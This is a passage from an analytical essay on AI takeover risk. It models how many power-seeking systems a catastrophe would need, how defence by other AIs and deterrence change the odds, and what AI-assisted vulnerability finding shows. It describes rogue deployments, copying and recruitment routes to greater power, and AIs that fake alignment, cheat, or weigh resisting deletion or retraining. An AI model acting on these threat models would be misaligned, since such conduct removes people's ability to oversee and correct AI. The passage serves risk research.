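Nobody knows the value of f, which depends partly on whether the remaining systems would resist. But the model can still show how the number of power-seekers needed changes the risk. Take the earlier example of 1,000 equally capable systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of seeking power. The average share is 1 per cent whatever the correlation. Using the beta-binomial model from the previous section, the chances of reaching different shares are:

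| Correlation (ρ) | At least one system | At least 5% of systems | More than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.996% | about 1 in 10^19 | effectively 0 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.8% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 6% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 1.3% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the systems are independent, at least one will almost certainly seek power, but the chance that 50 or more do is effectively zero. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that any system seeks power falls to 7 per cent, but the chance that at least 50 do rises to about 3 per cent, and the chance that most do is about 0.7 per cent.

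If a catastrophe needs more than one power-seeking system but less than a majority, more correlation between failures can raise or lower the risk. For a 5 per cent threshold, the risk in the table is highest at a correlation of 0.1. Failures then cluster enough for 50 systems to go wrong together, but not so much that such clusters become very rare.

These numbers depend on the shape of the beta distribution. In the previous section's example, where a shared flaw had a 0.5 per cent chance of affecting every system, the chance that at least 5 per cent of systems seek power and the chance that a majority do are both only about 0.5 per cent, because almost all the risk of mass failure comes from the flaw.

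Capability won't be equal in practice, and concentrating it has much the same effect as correlation. If all systems have the same p and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of F, which measures how widely the share can vary around its average, is:

Var(F) = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

H is the sum of the squared fractions, which economists also use to measure how concentrated a market is. For 1,000 equal systems, H is 0.001. If one system instead has 60 per cent of all capability and 400 others have 0.1 per cent each, H is about 0.36. F then varies about as much as it would with a huge number of equal systems and a correlation of 0.36, even if the systems are independent. The chance that power-seeking systems hold more than half of all capability is 1 per cent, which is the chance that the biggest system seeks power.

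### How high p must be

The model also gives an upper limit on the risk that holds for any pattern of correlation and any division of capability. If p is the average chance of seeking power, weighted by capability, then:

P(F ≥ f) ≤ p / f

If the share reached f more often than this, its average would have to be higher than p. With p at 1 per cent, the chance of reaching a 50 per cent share can't be more than 2 per cent. The formula also gives the minimum p for a given level of danger. For a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe:

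| Threshold share (f) | Minimum average p |
|---|---|
| One of 1,000 equal systems | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% of capability | 1 in 200 |
| 50% of capability | 1 in 20 |

The bottom row needs an average p 500 times as high as the top row. A defender who argues from rare failures in a large population might be able to establish an average p close to the top row's. To reach the bottom row's, she would have to show that a randomly chosen unit of AI capability has at least a 5 per cent chance of belonging to a power-seeking system.

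Even the bottom row doesn't require p to be above one half. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in a widely used training method makes every system seek power. Any given system is then 95 per cent likely to be safe, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they are all dangerous. A catastrophe that needs a majority can happen only if the typical-system premise is true, but someone worried about it only has to show a real chance that the premise is true. The defender therefore needs evidence of a common cause that could affect most systems, and many separate chances for something to go wrong don't provide it.

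### How a few can become many

The outcome depends on the share of capability that power-seekers hold when it is decided, which could be much larger than the share they started with. In a world of 1,000 equal systems, one power-seeker begins with 0.1 per cent of capability. If it made 998 equally capable copies of itself on new computers, which would take about ten doublings, it and its copies would match the other 999 systems. If it persuaded or hijacked existing systems instead, 499 recruits would be enough to give it half, because every recruit also weakens the other side.

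Copying software is easy, but each copy needs a computer to run on. Carlsmith lists hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways for an AI to get more computing power, and notes that chip factories cost billions of dollars. Money would help, but an AI would have to earn or steal it, often in competition with others. Large projects are also hard to hide. He includes these obstacles partly to show that going from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial", even for very capable systems.

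METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the early stages of this kind of growth in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their developer's permission. According to *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026*, an online summary of the study, agents at the time plausibly had both the ability and a reason to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. A few could therefore have started, but they would have had trouble surviving a serious attempt to remove them. The finding is specific to the agents of early 2026, and AI capabilities have advanced quickly since then.

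Recruitment could be faster than copying because the recruits already have computers and access. One agent's example can change how others behave, as in Vaid's experiments, where most agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. PulseAugur's *AI risk reports must account for deployment-time misalignment spread* summarises an argument that misalignment spreading between systems already in use is a plausible near-term path to consistently hostile AI, and possibly a bigger risk than misalignment that develops in training.

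If this is right, tests on isolated systems would underestimate p. Suppose 1 system in 1,000 would seek power on its own and each of these recruits nine others. The average share is then 1 per cent, ten times the share those tests would measure, and the upper limit on the risk rises by the same factor. But no experiment has yet measured how readily one AI could recruit others to seek power over people. That would be a far more serious violation than copying a cheat in a programming exercise.

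Power-seeking systems could also accumulate slowly, without copying themselves or recruiting others. Suppose that five systems start seeking power every month. If people find and remove half of the power-seekers each month, the number settles at around ten. If they remove only 1 per cent each month, it climbs towards 500. The difference comes from the removal rate, since the same number of systems start seeking power each month in both cases.

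Carlsmith gives several reasons why correction might fail. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after release because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk. Punishing a system for lying might teach it to tell only the lies that people can't detect. Some systems might be too disruptive to remove. He imagines one with so many backup copies that destroying them all would require shutting down the internet.

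But bad incidents often make people more careful. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and he thinks a frightening enough AI failure could lead to bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. Slow accumulation can therefore lead to catastrophe only if the failures are hard to see or not alarming enough to provoke this response.

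### Where the burden moves

If a catastrophe needs more than a few power-seekers, the argument depends less on Carlsmith's premise 4, that some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, than on his premise 5, that this will grow into the disempowerment of humanity. In 2021, Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 65 per cent probability if the earlier premises were true, and premise 5 a 40 per cent probability if premise 4 was also true. Multiplying his probabilities for all six premises gave about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

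He warned that these numbers were unstable. His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals ranging from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent but did not publish new figures for the individual premises.

On the 2021 numbers, a larger AI population would by itself raise the total only a little. If there were so many systems that premise 4 was certain, and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. Making premise 5 certain instead would raise it to 12.8 per cent. Even 7.9 per cent is probably too high, because the extra cases in which premise 4 came true would tend to be ones where only a few systems sought power, and these seem less likely than the others to end with humanity disempowered.

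Carlsmith remarked that the human position would be tenuous if "basically all" of the most capable systems sought power. He was discussing whether power-seeking would succeed, so the remark also bears on premise 5. He did not claim that humans would be safe if fewer of these systems sought power. The remark concerns only the *most capable* systems, which might be few. If three systems held 90 per cent of the world's AI capability, all three could seek power while the typical system, counting each system equally, was harmless.

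Researchers still disagree about whether rare misbehaviour is enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asked colleagues to consider AIs that do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He was about 90 per cent confident that current AIs fit this description. He thought that even if people never built any other kind, misaligned AI would still pose an existential risk (x-risk) of more than 10 per cent, because of what such systems might do on the remaining inputs.

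Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, and thought most of the risk came from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. But he also thought AIs that only rarely have such goals significantly raise the chance that consistent ones will follow. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the description of mostly well-behaved AIs would also fit human slaves. Someone's obedience on most days is weak evidence of what they would do if they had a real chance to escape.

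Cotton-Barratt combines the two premises, holding that a few failures matter mainly because they could lead to a world in which dangerous systems are common. A defender of this view has to explain how that would happen and how likely it is. Cotton-Barratt guessed, without much confidence, that rare failures raise the chance of such a world by less than a factor of two.

### Why the present risk is low

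Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it assesses its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Anthropic concludes that undetected severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It is less able to rule out the context-dependent kind, and claims only that the expected harm is low. But it thinks catastrophic harm is "likely" to be prevented if the misalignment is context-dependent, and only "somewhat likely" to be prevented if it is pervasive.

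The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in the company's cybersecurity tests.

METR reviewed the August assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version,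 they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's main reason for judging the risk low concerns the threshold more than any model's propensity to seek power. If all of today's AI systems together couldn't disempower humanity, then f is in effect above 100 per cent, and the risk would be low even if every system wanted to seek power. Limited capability can also make power-seekers easier to catch, but this too affects whether they succeed more than whether they try. METR's conclusion is therefore compatible with both the typical-system premise and the some-system premise, and critics of either premise can't use it as evidence that AI systems have safe goals.

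Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, also argues that a limitation of AI systems protects people from a sudden takeover for now, because agents are much less reliable than they are capable. A plan with 500 steps, each of which works 99 per cent of the time, would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time if any mistake ruined it. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so unreliability is weaker protection than this calculation suggests. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap between capability and reliability to last.

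Limited capability could also stop being a protection quite soon. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Such automation could speed up the development of more capable systems. As AI systems become more capable, f falls, and the argument that the risk is low has to rely more on what they are disposed to do. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

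## When other AI systems could stop a power-seeking minority

Once AI systems could together disempower humanity, the outcome depends heavily on what the systems that don't seek power do. If those systems hold most of the capability and work for people, a power-seeking minority has to defeat them as well as the humans. This may be a critic's best answer to the some-system premise, which allows that most systems are harmless.

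### The case for defence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He thinks the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, with an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, is a poor and isolated state today, but Barak thinks it might well have ruled the world if someone had moved it 200 years into the past. He accepts that a hostile superintelligence without rivals would doom humanity, but he denies that any system could be intelligent enough to do so regardless of what else exists.

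Barak uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attack, defence and ordinary business. Societies stay orderly today because they spend more on policing and defence than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI would make both sides more effective, perhaps unequally, but he sees no reason to think the attackers' advantage would be unlimited. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to rise faster than the damage it does. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extremely hard.

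Barak's third category, ordinary business, weakens the argument more than it first appears to. If power-seekers control 1 per cent of the world's computing power, they seem to be outmatched 99 to 1. But most of the other 99 per cent will be used for work such as writing software and answering customers. If only 2 per cent of the total goes into defence, the defenders' advantage in computing power is 2 to 1, at least until people notice the threat and move resources. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety at all times.

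A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that vastly superhuman AIs will arrive in a world very different from today's if AIs that roughly match humans at software engineering and computer security exist for several years first. The superhuman AIs would then have to overcome people who already have capable AIs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made a similar case in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), a review of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. He described society as a collection of badly behaved agents that competition keeps in check, citing Amazon and China, which he considered very misaligned and probably power-seeking. He expected that people could tell one AI to fight another, and that governments could block chip shipments to a rogue system or bomb its data centres. He thought a takeover would require either an AI that improved itself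 too quickly for anyone to respond, or many AIs that all deceived people for years.

### What the critics replied

Carlsmith answered Aschenbrenner in the margins of the review. He agreed that misaligned AIs might keep each other in check, but said this would help humans only if humans also stayed competitive. He imagined several very powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None could defeat the others, but humans would still lose control of the future.

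Carlsmith thought it would be great if people could stay competitive by building aligned AIs as capable as the misaligned ones. Failing that, they might rely on other advantages, such as control of computer chips, good cybersecurity and any useful work they could get from misaligned systems, but he regarded this as a temporary fix at best. Getting one misaligned AI to fight another requires control over its opportunities and incentives, which is close to the original problem of alignment. People who want their AI to win also have a reason to give it more resources and autonomy.

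Much of this reply assumes that alignment has failed generally. Carlsmith wrote that if nobody has worked out how to build aligned APS systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones. That is close to the typical-system premise, and the reply is much weaker if only a few systems are misaligned.

In the discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, readers questioned Barak about this more favourable case. One argued that superintelligent AIs could fit a century of technological progress into about five years, producing many lethal technologies that each needed its own defence. If there were ten, and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of coping with each, they would have only about a 60 per cent chance of coping with them all. Barak answered that defence is not infinitely harder than attack. The reader agreed, but pointed out that it can still be too difficult, just as deflecting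 an asteroid is possible in principle but nobody could have done it in 1825.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the case of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. He thought that roughly 50 experts could in principle create them and that the bacteria could kill most people. Barak, who said he was no expert in biology, thought 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers. Greenblatt suspected that keeping deaths below 30 per cent might take more than 5,000, and another participant doubted that the attack was feasible.

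If defenders need r times the attackers' resources to hold them off, attackers win once their share of the total exceeds the threshold *f* = 1/(1 + r). The value of r is disputed, and these estimates of it are guesses. The threshold is 50 per cent if r is 1, but only about 1 per cent if r is 100, in which case a small minority could be enough.

A destructive attack can also change each side's share of resources. Greenblatt gave the example of an AI that starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 per cent of what its opponents have. If its own resources survive, it ends up with about twice as much as everyone else together. Greenblatt still agreed that people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI. He guessed that defence would not be at much of a disadvantage once technology had reached its limits, but he was more worried about the period before then.

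Another reader accepted that things would probably be fine if many countries and companies had superintelligent AIs and most of these were aligned, but expected power to be much more concentrated. In this reader's scenario, one leading project would run many AIs that were copies of each other or had very similar training. Barak agreed that no single entity should hold all the power. His argument depends on the defenders being independent of the attackers, and copies of the attacking model would not be independent.

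### One ruler or many

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, whether the future will belong to one superintelligent AI or to several. They tentatively think several would be safer. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned, but if a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will be advocates for humans.

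Whether the large population is safer than a single ruler depends on how many aligned systems are needed to protect humans. With 100 independent systems, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least five are aligned but almost no chance that a majority are. If a few aligned systems can protect people, perhaps by joining coalitions as small countries do, the population is much safer. If protection takes a majority, the population is more dangerous, because a single ruler offers a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the systems is aligned, but they don't estimate how large that must be.

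The comparison also relies on the systems being independent. If they would all succeed or fail together, like copies of one model, a population would be no safer than a single ruler.

The premise that some systems will seek power implies nothing as bad as a world in which 90 per cent of superintelligent systems are misaligned. If only 10 per cent were misaligned, a single ruling system would still have a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, while a population of 100 independent systems would almost certainly have an aligned majority. The case for having many systems is therefore far stronger if only a few of them seek power.

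### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then try to work out when one system would end up ruling alone. In their *lag-attack-defence model*, two AIs reach a dangerous level of ability one after the other. The first tries to disable the second permanently before the second can protect itself. Three lengths of time decide the result:

- *Lag time* is how far the second system is behind the first.
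- *Attack time* is how long the first system needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- *Defence time* is how long the second system needs to plan and set up its defence.

The first system wins if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

If an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 5, a lag of 7 days means the defence is ready on day 12, too late to stop the attack. With a lag of 4 days, the defence is ready on day 9 and the attack fails. The time each system needs to become dangerous does not affect the outcome, because in this model it is the same for both. The lag gives the attacker a head start, so a defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses.

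Nobody knows these times, so the paper gives two ways of working with probabilities. One is to assign a probability to each possible ordering. Someone might expect the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack:

| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the first system win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
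| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the first system is sure to win. The four orderings in which this happens have a total probability of 0.92, so the chance of a single ruler is at least 0.92.

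The other way is to treat each time as a random quantity with a bell-curve distribution. The paper gives two examples, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

If the times are in days, the attacker in the top row finishes an average of 57 days before the defence is ready. In the bottom row, it finishes an average of 12 days after the defence is ready, and would win only if the outcome were nearly three standard deviations better for it than average. The results differ so much because the assumed times do, and the paper doesn't present either result as a forecast.

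When there are more than two AI systems, one that tries to take over must defeat all the others. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of 20 rivals, it would beat them all only 12 per cent of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rivals, since one of them might attack it while it prepares.

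The model's defenders protect only themselves, which is an important limitation when it is used to argue about human safety. The paper uses "AGI" to mean a general AI that is strategic and seeks power, and it counts the defence as successful if the second AI survives. Two AIs could each make their own servers impossible to attack while humanity lost everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become "civilian casualties" of a long war between AIs. They also think that a conflict between AIs and humans would look more like a conventional war, which their model doesn't describe well. The chance of a single ruler, whether 0.003 or 0.92, is therefore not the chance of catastrophe, because humanity could lose everything without a single ruler, and a single ruler might be aligned.

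The basic model also assumes that the first system always attacks. If only one system in 1,000 would do so, the first one probably won't, and the lag then favours defence. A later system that attacks wins only if its lag and attack time together are shorter than the leader's defence time. With the average times in the top row, lag and attack take 66 days and defence takes 3. So the head start that would make a hostile leader almost unbeatable also makes an aligned leader almost impossible to surprise. Defending the some-system premise therefore requires the power-seeker to be at or near the front, or the leaders to neglect defence. The leaders' defence would have to protect people as well as their own computers.

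### When one attacker is enough

Economists distinguish between weakest-link and best-shot problems. In a weakest-link problem, everyone is only as safe as the least protected point, as on an island where the sea can come in over the lowest stretch of wall. In a best-shot problem, one success protects everyone, as when several batteries fire at a missile and only one has to hit it.

If an attacker needs to get through only one of 100 defences, and each has a 99 per cent chance of holding, the attacker succeeds 63 per cent of the time. Defenders may have far more resources in total and still lose, because they have to spread those resources over everything worth protecting. But if any one of ten independent defenders can stop an attack, and each has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the attack succeeds about once in 1,000 times. As with Dung and Mai's layers of protection, this low rate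 depends on the defenders failing independently, so ten copies of the same monitoring program would be no better than one.

A weapon that spreads by itself creates a weakest-link problem, because one release may be enough. Defenders usually have more chances to stop an AI from taking and keeping control of the world, because it would have to complete many steps in secret. If each of 20 steps carried a 10 per cent risk of discovery, the AI would complete them all unnoticed only about 12 per cent of the time. Barak makes a similar point about chatbot misuse. Someone who wants dangerous information needs only one answer that the model should have refused, but if the company also investigates suspicious requests, that person has to escape notice every time.

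The balance between attack and defence can also change as both sides spend more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, more investment by each side helps the attacker at first, but favours the defender once investment is high enough. They call this *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive scaling.

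A small example shows how this can happen with software. Take a program with 20 flaws, and suppose that the attacker and the defender search for them separately and are equally good at finding them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can get in if it finds at least one that the defender missed:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can get in |
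|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When the attacker and defender both find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better searching by both sides mostly helps the attacker. Once both find nearly all the flaws, the attacker has almost none left to exploit. A weak attacker does even worse, with only about a 4 per cent chance of getting in if it finds 2 per cent of the flaws and the defender finds 90 per cent.

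The example assumes that the number of flaws is fixed and that every repair reaches every user. New software brings new flaws, and with 1,000 programs like this one, even the weak attacker would almost certainly get into some of them. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* also concerns AI that scales up existing capabilities, so it gives less reassurance about an entirely new weapon that has no defence yet.

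Outcomes may not improve steadily as the advantage shifts from attackers to defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and does relatively little damage. States do worst in between, where they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. If AI conflicts worked similarly, people caught between evenly matched systems might suffer badly even if the aligned side never lost. A quick war between AI systems could still be catastrophic, even if it were less damaging, because it could leave humanity permanently out of power.

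### How defence changes the chance of an attempt

Defence can affect whether a power-seeking system tries to gain power, as well as whether it succeeds. In that case, the per-system probability, p, depends partly on the world around the system. A system with the same goals might have a high p in a poorly defended world and a low p in a well-defended one.

After his 2021 report, Carlsmith developed a framework for asking when an AI would rationally try to take over the world. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and it must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Even then, it will try only if it prefers its best takeover plan to its best harmless alternative. Carlsmith lists five things that affect this choice:

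- how satisfied the AI would be with the harmless alternative;
- how much it would value the world it could have after a successful takeover;
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing;
- how likely it thinks the takeover is to succeed;
- how much it dislikes the results of trying and failing.

If the AI simply weighs outcomes by their probability, these can go into one inequality. Let S be the value it places on success, after subtracting its objections to the means, F the value of failure, and B the value of the harmless alternative. If S is the best of the three and F the worst, the AI will try when its chance of success, q, satisfies:

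q > (B − F) / (S − F)

If failure (F) is valued at 0 and success (S) at 100, an AI that values the harmless alternative at 60 will seek power only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, while one that values the alternative at 5 will do so at any chance above 5 per cent.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk avoids this calculation by assuming that some AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, an AI has little reason to worry about failure, and it can probably find a method that doesn't conflict with its scruples. If takeover is hard, the risk of failure and the AI's scruples matter again. He mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that it has. The plan is much less attractive if there is even a 1 per cent chance that people will respond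 by destroying the paperclip.

This means that better defence can reduce the risk twice, since fewer systems try and fewer of those that try succeed. To see how large the effect could be, take 1,000 independent systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of having goals for which it might seek world control. Suppose that the chance of success these systems would demand before trying is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent:

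| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Per-system chance of an attempt (p) | Chance that at least one system tries | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 99% | 92% |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 39% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 0.025% |

If success becomes ten times less likely, each system's chance of a successful takeover falls by a factor of 100, because the chance of an attempt and the chance that it works each fall by a factor of ten. This assumes that the odds of success systems require before they try are spread evenly. If most of the systems would try at any odds, the chance of an attempt would hardly fall.

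Some systems may have nothing to lose. If a system expects its developers to delete it tomorrow, B may be no better than F, so any chance of success is worth taking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the same result in a version of their model where the AIs weigh costs and benefits. They predict that the first system will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. They are more pessimistic than Carlsmith partly because they start with a system that already seeks power and gains a lot by removing its rivals. Carlsmith leaves open whether the system is satisfied enough, or has strong enough scruples, to leave its rivals alone.

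Deterrence also requires the attacker to judge its chances correctly. Barak remarks that attacks such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11 might never have happened if the attackers had predicted the results better, since those results mostly did not serve their aims. More intelligent AIs might therefore be easier to deter. But in a large population, the systems most likely to act are those that overestimate their chances. Most of their attempts would fail but could still do a lot of harm.

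AIs may also have less reason to attack if they can gain lawfully. One commenter on Carlsmith's framework argued that an AI could get much of what it wants by selling its work and buying what it needs, and that everyone who stood to lose from a takeover, including other misaligned AIs, would resist it. Another replied that people could still lose out badly if AIs gained power gradually and without violence. A high B makes a sudden attack less attractive, but people may still lose control if the lawful alternative is for AIs to accumulate most of the world's wealth.

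### Waiting, alliances and slower defenders

An AI that decides not to attack because it would probably lose may attack later if a war or a software failure weakens the defences. Deterrence lowers p for now but doesn't change the AI's goals. It may also give people fewer warnings. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at recognising which attempts people would detect and stop, so there could be fewer visible failures even if alignment hasn't improved.

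Waiting is risky for the AI too. Its developers may retrain or replace it, and rivals may grow faster than it does. If it is secretly gathering resources and has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month, it has about an even chance of remaining hidden for three years. But if it only waits, investigators will have very little to find.

Power-seeking systems might also join forces or recruit some of the defenders. Aschenbrenner found this implausible, particularly for the military AIs of rival countries, whose developers would have trained them to fight each other. Carlsmith agreed that AIs were unlikely to unite against humans as a single bloc at first. He expected complicated bargaining between people and misaligned AIs instead, which he found somewhat comforting. An alliance also makes takeover less attractive to each member, because AIs with different goals would have to share what they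 won.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to fight instead of making deals, arguing that a stronger AI can't credibly promise to leave a weaker one alone, since it would still gain by attacking later. Weaker members of an AI alliance against humanity would have the same reason to fear that stronger members would attack them after victory. Binding promises, if AIs found a way to make them, would make these alliances easier to form, but might also make agreements with people easier. Aligned systems may have an advantage in making agreements if they can show others that they keep their word.

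Finally, alignment might slow the defenders down. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system an *alignment tax*. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a few days can decide the outcome. If an attack takes 30 days, the defender's lag is 15 days and a defence takes 10, the defence is ready five days early. Adding ten days of safety checks to the lag would make it five days late.

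One of Barak's readers expected the most powerful AIs at any given time to be misaligned, because companies that took more care would fall behind. Barak thought the opposite pressure might be stronger, since customers need AIs that do what they are told. Other readers answered that an AI pretending to be aligned could be just as useful, or seem so, until it was too late. On this view, the market would reward AIs for appearing aligned, so careful developers would gain no advantage from making theirs actually aligned.

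Safety measures that make defenders slightly less effective matter little if the defenders have an overwhelming lead. If aligned systems have 99 per cent of all capability and safety measures make them 20 per cent less effective, they still outmatch the rest by 79 to 1. Safety measures that slow the growth of the defenders' capability are more dangerous because the effect compounds. If the power-seekers' capability doubled every two months and everyone else's every three, a minority that started 99 to 1 behind would catch up in a little over three years, unless the majority noticed and stopped it first.

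## What software security and checks between models show about defence

Software security provides the best measurements so far of what happens when AI strengthens attackers and defenders at the same time. Both sides search the same code for the same vulnerabilities, often with similar AI models. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, for example to read private data or take control of a computer. Public bodies and companies give most known vulnerabilities a number, and several organisations list the ones that attackers have used, so researchers can count both.

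AI has made finding software vulnerabilities much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with AI's help.

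### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers have used only a small share of published vulnerabilities. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026, including some published earlier. That is 1.4 for every 100 vulnerabilities published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023.

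The number of exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent compared with the previous six months, but the ratio fell because the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both numbers, does not divide one by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue vulnerability numbers. Publishing many trivial flaws would lower the ratio without making anyone safer.

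Other figures in Garrity's report are more reassuring. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 per cent, which is no higher than the rate for other flaws. Garrity thinks that, for now, giving defenders access to the most advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. He also warns that evidence of an attack can take months or years to appear.

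Some of the evidence favours attackers. Among flaws that were attacked, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers, who keep a separate count, had recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to study updates and announcements, which reveal where a flaw is in software that hasn't yet been updated. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

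Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovers let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. AI tools also have flaws. Researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens in software that connects AI assistants to other systems, and many still had no fix when Matthews (2026) reported on them in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. Attackers could therefore get into a network through the AI system that guards it.

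The low share of exploited flaws, 1.4 per cent, reflects attackers' goals and staffing as well as the strength of the defence. A gang that makes its money from a few reliable flaws does not need thousands more, and it has a limited number of people to exploit them. Those goals and staffing limits could change quickly. A power-seeking AI that could run many attacks at once might find a use for flaws that criminals ignore.

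### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Finding a flaw is enough for an attacker who can exploit it. A defender must also confirm that the flaw is real, tell whoever maintains the program, wait for a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to look for flaws in important software, shows how much can get stuck along the way. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November:

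| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
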